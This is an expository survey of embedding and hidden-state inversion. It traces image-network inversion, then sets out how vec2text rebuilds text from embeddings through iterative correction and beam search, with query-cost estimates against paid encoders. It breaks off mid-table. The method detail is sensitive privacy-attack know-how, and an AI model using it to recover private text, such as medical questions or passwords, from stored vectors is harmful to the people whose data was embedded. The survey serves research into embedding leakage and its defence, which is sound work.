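# Inverting embeddings and hidden states back into input text

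## What it means to invert a representation

Inverting a neural network means recovering an input from something the network computed from that input. When the network processes language, the input is a text, and what it computes is usually a vector, an ordered list of several hundred or thousand numbers. Organisations now store such vectors in bulk. For example, a company that wants to search its documents by meaning can compute a vector for each one and send only the vectors to an outside database service. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) found that such a service could often rebuild short passages from their vectors. Inversion also matters in interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally. Researchers read a model's vectors to learn about the model, so they need to know how much of what they read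 is only the input in another form.

### From text to vectors

Language software handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. A text encoder maps a whole sequence of tokens to one vector, called the embedding. We can write the encoder as a function $\phi: \mathbb{V}^n \to \mathbb{R}^d$, where $\mathbb{V}$ is the vocabulary, $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the vector, which depends on the encoder but is the same for every text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested three encoders with vector lengths of 768 (GTR-base, which anyone can download), 1,024 (Mistral's mistral-embed) and 1,536 (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small).

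Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A search engine embeds the query and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.

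A language model of the kind behind chat assistants produces many vectors for one text. It starts with one vector per token and passes them all through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to what it receives, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

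Here $h_\ell$ holds the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the intermediate sum after the attention update. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In these models, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the state at position 5 depends only on the first five tokens, while the state at the last position can depend on the whole text. The model uses the top-layer state at the last position to compute a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities.

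Inversion depends heavily on whether there is one vector per text or one per token. Suppose each vector has length 768. An embedding gives an attacker 768 numbers whether the text has 32 tokens or 500. For a 32-token text, one layer of a language model gives 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, and the attacker can work out the first token from the first vector, then the second token from the second vector, and so on. An embedding can't be inverted token by token like this because every token contributes to the single vector, and a longer text has to fit more information into it. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings from an older OpenAI encoder and recovered 60.9% of passages word for word when the passages averaged 32 tokens, and 8.0% when they averaged 81.

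### The problem, stated exactly

Let $f$ be any map from a text $x$ to a representation $e = f(x)$. The map can be an encoder, a language model up to some layer, or a full language model that outputs next-token probabilities. Exact inversion is the task of finding $x$ from $e$.

Approximate inversion has two versions that are easy to confuse. One asks for a text $x'$ whose representation $f(x')$ is close to $e$. The other asks for a text $x'$ that is close to $x$ as a piece of writing. An attacker who can run $f$ can check closeness between vectors, but only somebody who has the original can check closeness between texts. Morris and colleagues state the problem in terms of vectors,

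$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e),$$

whereas *TextCrafter* (2025), a proposal for defending embeddings, counts an attack as successful when the similarity between the original and the reconstructed text exceeds some threshold.

The two versions agree if different texts always get clearly different vectors. Morris and colleagues assume this, at least to the extent that an attacker who reaches a cosine similarity of exactly 1 can treat the text as confirmed. The assumption held in their experiments, though they cite earlier work that constructed texts with very similar embeddings but no words in common. A pre-image of $e$ is any input that $f$ maps to $e$. If $f$ is injective (it never maps two inputs to the same output), then $x$ is the only pre-image. Otherwise, a search can return the wrong text even if that text's embedding matches $e$ exactly.

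Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $10^{143}$ sequences of length 32. Every practical method must therefore avoid most of the search, whether by training a network to guess the text, following gradients, or exploiting the token-by-token structure of hidden states.

### Present, extractable, accessible, used

People who write that a vector "contains" or "leaks" a text may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

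**Is the information present?** Information theory answers this with conditional entropy, $H(x \mid e)$: the uncertainty about $x$ that would remain for an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. If it is zero, $e$ determines $x$. Further computation on a representation can destroy information about the input but cannot add any. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) spells this out for a model choosing between candidate answers. If $Z$ is the correct answer, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the scores for the candidates and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest score, then

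$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z}).$$

The paper's example has two candidates, numbered 0 and 1, with scores $0$ and $Z - 2$, where $Z$ is either 0 or 1. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks candidate 0, and its choice gives no information about $Z$. But anyone who sees the second score can work out $Z$.

**Can anyone extract it at a feasible cost?** Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure the message carries a lot of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but nobody who lacks the key can use it. Their alternative fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can actually run. It then defines $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$ as the lowest average log loss (the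 penalty for giving the true answer a low probability) that any predictor in the family achieves on $Y$ when it sees $X$. The usable information is the improvement over seeing nothing:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

With an unrestricted family this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a restricted one, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

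A language model's hidden state can contain enough information to identify the prompt and still be hard to invert in practice. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions about how developers initialise and train a model, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last position, so the last state alone identifies the prompt. But their recovery algorithm requires the states at every position, and they leave an efficient method for the last state alone to future work.

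An attacker who has only a vector and doesn't know which encoder produced it is in a poor position to recover the text. Published methods assume one or more of the following kinds of access:

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs of texts and vectors | Training an inverter, a network that outputs text when given a vector |
| Queries to the encoder | Embedding a guess and comparing it with the target; also producing matched pairs at will |
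| Weights of the model | Computing gradients, and comparing hidden states at any layer |
| Outputs only | Working from next-token probabilities or generated text, with no internal vector at all |

Companies sell query access cheaply. Morris and colleagues put the 2023 price of embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each at $35. Training on the resulting embeddings is more expensive but within reach of a modest laboratory. Elaasar and Lopes estimate about 773 GPU-hours for their inverters against three encoders. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues has to run the model on candidate tokens and compare hidden states, so it suits an attacker who has the model and has obtained somebody else's internal states, for example from a leaked cache.

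**Does the model use the information?** This question concerns the network that produced the vector and has nothing to do with any attacker. The standard tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from an activation. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that the property is decodable, and leaves open whether later layers ever draw on it. To test use, researchers intervene. In amnesic probing they delete the direction $w$ that the probe relies on,

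$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, that is evidence of use. If it doesn't, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this kind of test on small two-layer models that they had trained to close nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the corresponding directions barely affected accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to the bracket it had to match, cut accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a randomly chosen link. Further interventions indicated that the decodable directions help to steer this attention link, so decodability and causal use are less separate than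 those figures suggest. Although the models were tiny, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a model needs a feature just because a probe can find it.

The reverse also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some states in the middle layers, but swapping those states between images changed the model's answer.

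Recovering a text from a hidden state is thus strong evidence that the text was present and extractable with the access in question, but it is not evidence that the model was still using the exact wording. This distinction matters especially for verbalizers, language models that describe another model's activations in words, because a verbalizer could reconstruct the input and then answer from the reconstruction.

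### Scoring a reconstruction

Exact match is the share of texts that an inverter recovers word for word. Definitions vary a little; Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalisation and stray spaces.

Token F1 compares the tokens in the two texts, ignoring order. Precision is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that occur in the original, recall is the share of the original's tokens that occur in the reconstruction, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. ROUGE-L applies the same formula to the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each run length from one to four tokens, BLEU computes the share of the reconstruction's runs that also occur in the original. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes reconstructions that are shorter than the original. Papers usually multiply all these scores by 100.

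Suppose the original is "The clinic moved Maria's biopsy from Monday to Friday", and count each of its nine words as a token. One inverter returns the sentence with "Thursday" in place of "Friday". Eight of the nine words match, so precision and recall are both 8/9 and token F1 is 0.89. Another inverter returns "The clinic moved Maria's biopsy from Friday to Monday". This sentence has the same nine words as the original in a different order, so its token F1 is 1.

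| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| …from Monday to Thursday | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| …from Friday to Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Both reconstructions score zero on exact match, and both give the wrong day for Maria's clinic visit. Either would still be enough for an eavesdropper who only wanted to know that Maria was having a biopsy. The score that matters depends on what information is sensitive, and none of these measures singles out the words that reveal it.

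Experimental results show the same divergence, so a figure for "recovery" means little unless the measure is known. Morris and colleagues report that a plain inverter, which makes one guess without correcting it, reached a token F1 of 67 on 32-token Wikipedia passages but an exact match of 0. Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction is even more forgiving. In the same experiments, it was 0.99 for two versions of their corrected method, vec2text, although one recovered 40% of passages exactly and the other 92%. Elaasar and Lopes also report BERTScore, which compares texts using another language model's vectors for their tokens. It exceeded 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose they tried, while exact match ranged from 8% to 47%.

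### What the inverter supplies by itself

An inverter is itself a language model. In training it sees a great many texts paired with their vectors, and it learns a distribution $p(x \mid e)$ over texts given a vector. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid e) \propto p(e \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the prior, the probability of the text without any information from the vector. If the encoder always gives the same text the same vector, $p(e \mid x)$ is 1 when $x$ is a pre-image of $e$ and 0 otherwise, so a perfect inverter would need the prior only to choose among pre-images. Real inverters decode the vector imperfectly, and when they cannot determine a word from it, they fill in a plausible one.

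An example from Morris and colleagues shows how the prior can supply wrong details. The original sentence introduces Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name, month and country, but gave 11 August 1974 as the date of birth and Erlangen, another German town, as the birthplace. A reader couldn't tell from the wording that the name was recovered and the town invented. Three more rounds of correction produced the exact sentence, so the vector did contain the missing details. A wrong detail in a reconstruction may therefore mean either that the vector lacks the information or that the inverter failed to extract it.

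Methods that don't train an inverter also have priors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses an ordinary language model to propose likely continuations of a sentence, and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The language model makes these proposals fluent regardless of what information the target embedding contains.

Comparing the inverter's score with the score it gets from no vector, or from the vector of some other text, separates the vector's contribution from the prior's. Xu and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to define usable information. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no such control. Their highest exact-match rate, 47.4%, came on health questions, many of which may follow stock patterns such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so the prior probably accounts for some of that figure. It is unlikely to account for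 most of it, because the texts were 60 to 80 characters long and a model without the vector would seldom guess one exactly. The prior can inflate token F1 and BERTScore much more easily, because common words and a familiar sentence structure are enough to raise them.

Passwords are a harder test because knowledge of ordinary prose helps little in guessing them. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing inverter to embeddings of passwords from a 2015 leak and recovered a fraction of them, including some strong ones.

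## Early inversion of image networks

Researchers have inverted small neural networks since the 1980s, but the two methods still used in text inversion took their modern form in image research in 2014 and 2015. One adjusts an input until its representation matches a given vector, and the other trains a second network to turn representations back into inputs.

Both lines of work used AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet passes the photograph through five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and then three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on the whole image. The last layer gives one score per category, much as a language model gives one score per token. The values at a given layer are the image's features at that layer, and they serve as the representation $e$.

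### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took the features $e = f(x_0)$ of a photograph $x_0$ and looked for an image with nearly the same features. Leaving aside a rescaling of the pixel values, their objective is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{\|f(x) - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} |x_{i,j}|^6 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} \left[ (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right].$$

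The first term measures the mismatch between the candidate image's features and the target. The other two are regularisers, which penalise images that don't look like photographs. The sum of sixth powers stops pixel values from growing far beyond their normal range, and the last sum penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the algorithm runs the current image through the network, computes the objective, uses backpropagation to find how a small change in each pixel would affect it, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it. This takes several hundred steps, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout. Because the starting image is noise, all the information about $x_0$ in the result comes from $e$, and the rest of the image comes from the regularisers.

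The objective corresponds to the negative logarithm of the product $p(e \mid x)\,p(x)$ in Bayes' rule. The regularisers act as a crude prior over images, and the search is for the single most probable image given $e$ and that prior.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of AlexNet for 100 test photographs. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's features and the target features, divided by the average distance between the features of two different test photographs. At an error of 100%, the reconstruction is no closer to the target than another photograph would typically be. They also varied the weight on the smoothness penalty, and the "strong" setting below is 100 times the "weak" one.

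| Layer | Number of features | Error, weak penalty | Error, strong penalty | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 290,400 | 10.0% | 40.8% | Nearly the exact image |
| Fifth convolutional | 43,264 | 12.6% | 25.7% | The same scene, but fuzzier |
| First fully connected | 4,096 | 12.4% | 18.6% | Similar parts in a different composition |
| Last fully connected | 1,000 | 5.3% | 8.5% | Some recognisable parts, sometimes repeated at several places and sizes |

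Reconstructions from the last layer have the lowest error but are among the least faithful to the photograph. This can happen because the error compares features rather than images. The search can adjust all 154,587 values of a 227 × 227 pixel colour image to match only 1,000 numbers at the last layer.

Weakening the smoothness penalty improved the feature match but made the images look worse. At the deepest layers, the search then found very accurate matches that barely resembled natural images. A close match is therefore poor evidence that the search has found anything like the original, and the result looks like a photograph largely because of the regulariser.

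In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) looked for images that differed from the original but had the same features, because the differences would show what the network discards. For each of 24 photographs, they ran the search from 24 random starting points. The errors of the resulting images had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest regularisation. That exception weakens the check where it matters most, because they chose the strongest setting for the deepest layers. With suitable settings, AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same label as the original more than 80% of the time in most cases.

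The reconstructions varied more as the layers got deeper. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a picture of abstract art four times from a late convolutional layer of VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier. The texture was similar each time, but the edges ran in different directions and the patches of colour were in different places. Reconstructions of a bird from the fully connected layers showed several copies of the bird and its parts.

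### Training a network to reverse the features

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, kept AlexNet fixed and trained a separate decoder network for each layer to map that layer's features back to images. They trained each decoder on photographs paired with their features. The decoder for the last layer passes AlexNet's 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers and arranges the output as a 4 × 4 grid. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the grid's width and height and apply filters to fill in the gaps, producing a 128 × 128 pixel image.

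Training minimises the squared difference between the decoder's picture and the original, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(e)\|^2$. To see what this rewards, fix one feature vector $e$ and let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[x \mid e]$ be the average of all the photographs that could have produced it, weighted by how probable each one is. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - g(e)\|^2 \mid e\right] = \|g(e) - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \mu\|^2 \mid e\right].$$

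The decoder cannot affect the second term, so its best output is $g(e) = \mu$. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image. If the features fix the position of an edge, the edge is in the same place in every image averaged and stays sharp. Otherwise, the average spreads the edge over all its likely positions, and the picture blurs there.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016), a later paper by the same researchers, gives an extreme example. If the original is a pattern of black and white stripes, a reconstruction with perfect stripes shifted by one stripe width is wrong at every pixel. A uniformly grey image has half the Euclidean error, although it shows no stripes.

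Averaging is useful for analysis because the features determine whatever stays sharp for typical photographs. Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals but gradually lost fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even reconstructions from the last layer, however, had roughly the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places.

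Dosovitskiy and Brox examined colour more closely with a photograph of a red apple. They changed its hue to make green and blue versions, computed AlexNet's scores for each, and recovered the colour accurately from the scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero did little damage to the reconstruction, while keeping only those five did much more. Most of the information about the picture was therefore in the scores of categories to which AlexNet assigned low probabilities. The class probabilities contain the same information, because their logarithms equal the scores up to a shared constant.

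Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested whether reconstructions from the top layers were blurry because 1,000 numbers cannot record everything in a photograph. They let training adjust AlexNet's weights, so that the encoder and decoder learned to reconstruct images together. The errors at the higher layers fell far below those for the original AlexNet, and reconstructions from the fifth convolutional layer became almost perfect. Vectors of the same size could therefore hold much more of the image, and the difference in error is an estimate of how much AlexNet lost because it was trained only to classify.

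### Information from the decoder's training

A decoder also learns what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this by inverting HOG, a hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of edges in small cells. They computed HOG from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the features contained no colour, but trained the decoder to produce colour pictures. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, though it left some areas grey, including people in one photograph, and occasionally chose the wrong colour. The correct colours came from its training and from the content it could infer from the edges.

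They also fed the decoders random feature vectors, made by sampling each feature independently from its usual range of values. The decoders for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic pictures. These vectors did not come from photographs, so most of the realism came from the prior.

The 2016 paper by Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the plain squared error with a sum of three losses:

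$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{img}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}.$$

The feature loss compares the features of the output with those of the original, the adversarial loss rewards outputs that a second network mistakes for real photographs, and the image loss is the earlier squared error, which stabilises training. The feature loss was not enough by itself because, for each natural image, many unnatural images have the same features. The combined loss gave sharp pictures even from class probabilities, and Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the probabilities contain rich information about texture, colour and position. Sharpness is weak evidence for that conclusion, since the adversarial loss pushes the decoder to draw realistic texture whether or not the features determine it. A decoder trained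 on squared error alone gives blurrier pictures, but the blur shows which details the features leave undetermined.

### What each method can show

Optimising an image to match a feature vector produces an input that is unlike the original but has nearly the same features, which reveals distinctions that the network discards. A decoder trained with squared error on the same vectors instead shows what photographs with those features typically look like. Its output usually does not have those features itself, because it approximates an average of the photographs, and an average need not have the features that they share.

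Each method tends to do best on the error measure it optimises. On HOG, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error between features and found 28% for their search and 66% for HOGgles, an earlier inversion method. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error between images instead and found 0.63 for the search, 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.24 for their own decoder, where 1 is the average distance between two different test images. They acknowledge that their decoder should do best on this measure, since training minimises it directly.

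For the top layers of AlexNet, colour and position were largely missing from the optimised images, whereas the decoders recovered both. These findings are compatible because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images. An image with the wrong colours can nearly match the features, even though photographs with those features usually have the original's colours. The optimised images also matched the features only approximately, and some of the colour information may lie in the remaining mismatch.

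Mahendran and Vedaldi objected in 2016 that a decoder may return only an "average pre-image", which is less useful than a set of different pre-images for showing what a representation leaves ambiguous. They granted that decoders can be much faster. Dosovitskiy and Brox reported that a trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image and the search takes about 6 seconds. The decoder also needs only matched pairs of inputs and outputs, not the gradients of the network it inverts.

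### One target, many inputs

Shu (2026), an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that matching a target defines an equivalence class, the set of all pre-images of the target, rather than an inverse. The starting point, the regulariser and the path of the search determine which pre-image the search finds. Mahendran and Vedaldi had described the same set and studied it on purpose. Shu objects to treating one member as an account of what the features meant for the original input.

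Shu tested this on ResNet18, a later image classifier, with 16 images, running the search from three starting points for 2,000 steps each. The features of the optimised images had an average cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target. Pixel by pixel, the images had a cosine similarity of 0.035 with the originals and 0.101 with one another. Pixel similarity can be low even between an image and a shifted copy of it, and a feature similarity of 0.958 is not an exact match, but the three searches for the same target still ended at almost unrelated images.

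Shu's alternative works backwards from the chosen features towards the input, one part of the network at a time. At each stage it uses the network's local derivatives at the original input, together with linear maps fitted in advance on other images. Its outputs had a pixel similarity of 0.939 with the originals. The method can't recover an unknown input, because it needs the original to compute the derivatives. Shu acknowledges this and doesn't present the two figures as a strictly matched comparison.

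In one control, Shu combined the features of image A with the derivatives from image B. On ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A. The picture came almost entirely from the derivatives, so when the features and derivatives come from the same image, the output's resemblance to that image is not evidence that the features contain it. The choice of features mattered more in a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, but the output still resembled the image that supplied the derivatives.

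### Why text is harder

A search over images can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 and still have an image. A search over text can't make such small changes, because there is nothing between one vocabulary entry and the next. We can compute how to change a token's starting vector to improve the match, but a small step in that direction almost always produces a vector that belongs to no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token can undo the improvement.

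Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, faced this problem in the related task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They used a Gumbel-softmax layer, which allows a weighted mixture of tokens at each position during the search and pushes it towards a single token. *ContextBench* (2025) describes such early approaches as partially successful on smaller language models. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, instead swapped whole tokens and rewarded fluent text as well as high activation. A constraint of this kind serves the same purpose as the smoothness penalty for images. Without one, token searches for text pre-images usually return gibberish, as *ADAPT* (2026) notes of one widely used method.

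Shu also applied the source-grounded method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, and for the same reason the result is not text. For a passage of 16 tokens, the method returns 16 continuous vectors. Shu used the sizes of these vectors to measure which positions contributed most to a hidden representation, and did not turn the vectors into words.

A trained decoder has less trouble with tokens, because training adjusts only the decoder's weights, not the input. For text, it outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary and then chooses a token. The drawback is that a text decoder writes a definite word even when it is guessing, as with Nabo Gass's birthplace, whereas an image decoder trained with squared error blurs an edge if the features leave its position open.

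## How vec2text reconstructs text from an embedding

Morris and colleagues used vec2text to recover 92% of 32-token passages word for word. Like the image decoders of Dosovitskiy and Brox, vec2text learns from matched pairs, in this case texts and their embeddings. Unlike earlier text inverters, it also embeds its own output, compares the result with the target vector, and rewrites the text to reduce the difference.

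### Earlier attacks

Song and Raghunathan (*Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, 2020) applied both approaches from image research to sentence embeddings. In the first, the attacker has the encoder's weights and uses gradients to search for the input, representing each position as a weighted mixture of vocabulary entries. This reached a word-level F1 of 57 (out of 100) against a small recurrent encoder, but less than 1 against BERT, a 12-layer transformer. They then fitted a linear map to estimate the average of the input's word vectors from the final embedding, and searched for a few words whose vectors combine to give that average. This raised the score on BERT to 50.

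In the second approach, the attacker can only query the encoder. Song and Raghunathan embedded 200,000 sentences from books and trained a network to predict which words each sentence contained. On BERT embeddings, about 60% of the predicted words were correct, and the predictions covered about 59% of the words in the sentence. But the output is an unordered set of words, so it can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". Song and Raghunathan left recovering exact sequences as an open problem and suggested that language modelling might help.

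Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, took that route. They trained a GPT-2 model to write out the sentence, with the embedding in the place where the vector of the first token would normally go. If $w_0, w_1, \dots$ are the tokens of the sentence, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid \phi(x), w_0, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

the ordinary language-modelling loss with the embedding as extra context. The output is an ordered sentence, and it contains much more of the informative content. The word-set attacks had recovered less than 3% of the names of people, places and organisations in the two main test sets. The GPT-2 decoder recovered about 40% of them in casual chat and about 15% in a dataset based on Wikipedia. It reproduced about 10% of the chat sentences exactly, ignoring punctuation, but at most 1% of the Wikipedia sentences.

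Li and colleagues also tested how well a language model could guess the text without the embedding. They tuned another GPT-2 on the same chat data and gave it only the first token of each sentence and the preceding conversation. It reached a ROUGE-L of 22, while the attack scored between 56 and 65 depending on the encoder, so most of the attack's success came from the embeddings. Tragoudaras and Aslanidis (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, later reproduced the attack's findings on several encoders.

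Both methods recovered about half the words but almost no phrases when Morris and colleagues tried them on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base. The word-set method had a token F1 of 51 and a BLEU score of 0.3, and the GPT-2 decoder had a token F1 of 47 and a BLEU score of 1.0.

### The first guess

Vec2text starts with a base model that learns the distribution $p(x \mid e)$ from matched pairs. Given a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of texts, training chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the true texts most probable given their embeddings:

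$$\theta = \arg\max_{\hat\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log p(x \mid \phi(x); \hat\theta)\right].$$

The base model is built on T5-base, a published transformer with two halves. One half reads a sequence of vectors, normally one per token, and the other writes text one token at a time. An embedding is a single vector, so a small network first has to turn it into a sequence:

$$\text{EmbToSeq}(e) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 e).$$

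Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. GTR-base embeddings and T5-base's internal vectors both have length 768, so the projection turns 768 numbers into 12,288 and splits them into $s = 16$ vectors of length 768. These vectors serve as pseudo-tokens, which occupy token positions but correspond to no words. They depend only on $e$, so they contain no more information about the text than $e$ does. The projection only puts that information into a form that T5 can process.

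The base model then writes the text from left to right. Morris and colleagues describe this as moving the search over texts into the network's weights, so the attacker does the search computation once, during training, and then gets each guess in a single pass. The guesses resemble the originals but rarely match them exactly. On the Wikipedia passages, the base model had a BLEU of 31.9, far above the GPT-2 decoder's, and an exact match of 0. It can't check its output against $e$ or revise an early word if a later one doesn't fit.

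### Correcting the guess

An attacker who can query the encoder can embed the guess and see how far it is from the target. Call the current hypothesis $x^{(t)}$ and its embedding $\hat{e}^{(t)} = \phi(x^{(t)})$. A second network, the corrector, takes four inputs and writes a new text:

$$\big[\, \text{EmbToSeq}(e);\; \text{EmbToSeq}(\hat{e}^{(t)});\; \text{EmbToSeq}(e - \hat{e}^{(t)});\; w_1, \dots, w_n \,\big].$$

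The corrector reads the target embedding, the hypothesis embedding, the difference between the two, and the word vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the hypothesis text. A separate projection turns each of the first three into 16 pseudo-tokens, so for a 32-token hypothesis the corrector reads 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors. The difference gives the direction of the error explicitly, though the network could compute it from the other two embeddings.

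To train the corrector, Morris and colleagues ran the base model on the training texts, embedded its guesses, and trained the new network to produce the original text from each guess. The training data therefore contain only single corrections, from a first guess directly to the original text. At test time, the attacker applies the corrector repeatedly, which works even though later hypotheses are much closer to the target than a typical first guess. This is apparently because the first guesses in the training data vary widely in quality. Their average cosine similarity to the target was 0.924, and some were much closer.

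Mahendran and Vedaldi's image searches also reduced a mismatch step by step, but they used the network's gradient at every step. The corrector instead learns from examples which edits to a text tend to go with which errors in its embedding. Because it never uses the encoder's gradients, it works on an encoder that the attacker can reach only through a paid interface.

The table shows how vec2text reconstructs the biographical sentence about Nabo Gass. For each version, it lists the details that changed and the cosine similarity between that version's embedding and the target.

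| Version | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| After one correction | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After two corrections | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After three corrections | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

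The first correction fixed the year and completed the description, but replaced one wrong town with another. The second fixed the day and the town, leaving only a missing comma, which the third added. The version with the wrong day and town has the same similarity, to two decimal places, as the version missing only a comma, so an attacker who stops at 0.99 can't tell whether the remaining error is trivial.

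### Searching over whole sequences

Let $P_t(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is the text after $t$ corrections, and let $C(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the corrector rewrites $x$ as $x'$ when the target is $e$. The distribution over the next version then sums over every possible current version:

$$P_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x} P_t(x)\, C(x' \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many possible texts. The simplest approximation is a greedy search that keeps one hypothesis and corrects it repeatedly. But this can get stuck, with the corrector proposing the same text again or a slightly worse one.

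The better approximation is a beam search over whole sequences. The attacker keeps $b$ complete hypotheses, whereas ordinary beam search keeps partial sentences while a model writes token by token. In each round the corrector proposes $b$ revisions of each hypothesis, which gives up to $b \times b$ candidates. The attacker embeds them all, discards duplicates, and keeps the $b$ whose embeddings are closest to $e$. A revision replaces the earlier text only if its embedding is closer to $e$.

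This takes many queries, but they cost little. Morris and colleagues tried beam widths up to 8, which means up to 64 candidates per round and 3,200 over 50 rounds. For 32-token texts, that is about 100,000 tokens. At the 2023 price they cite, $0.0001 per thousand tokens, inverting one embedding would cost about one cent in encoder fees.

### Recovery in the original experiments

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter for GTR-base on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. They trained two more for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on MS MARCO, a collection of short passages from web pages, one for texts of up to 32 tokens and the other for texts of up to 128. They tested each on held-out texts from the same source. The table shows exact match, with BLEU in brackets.

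| Method | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 0.0% (31.9) | 0.0% (26.2) | 0.6% (17.0) |
| 1 correction | 0.0% (50.7) | 5.2% (44.1) | 1.4% (29.9) |
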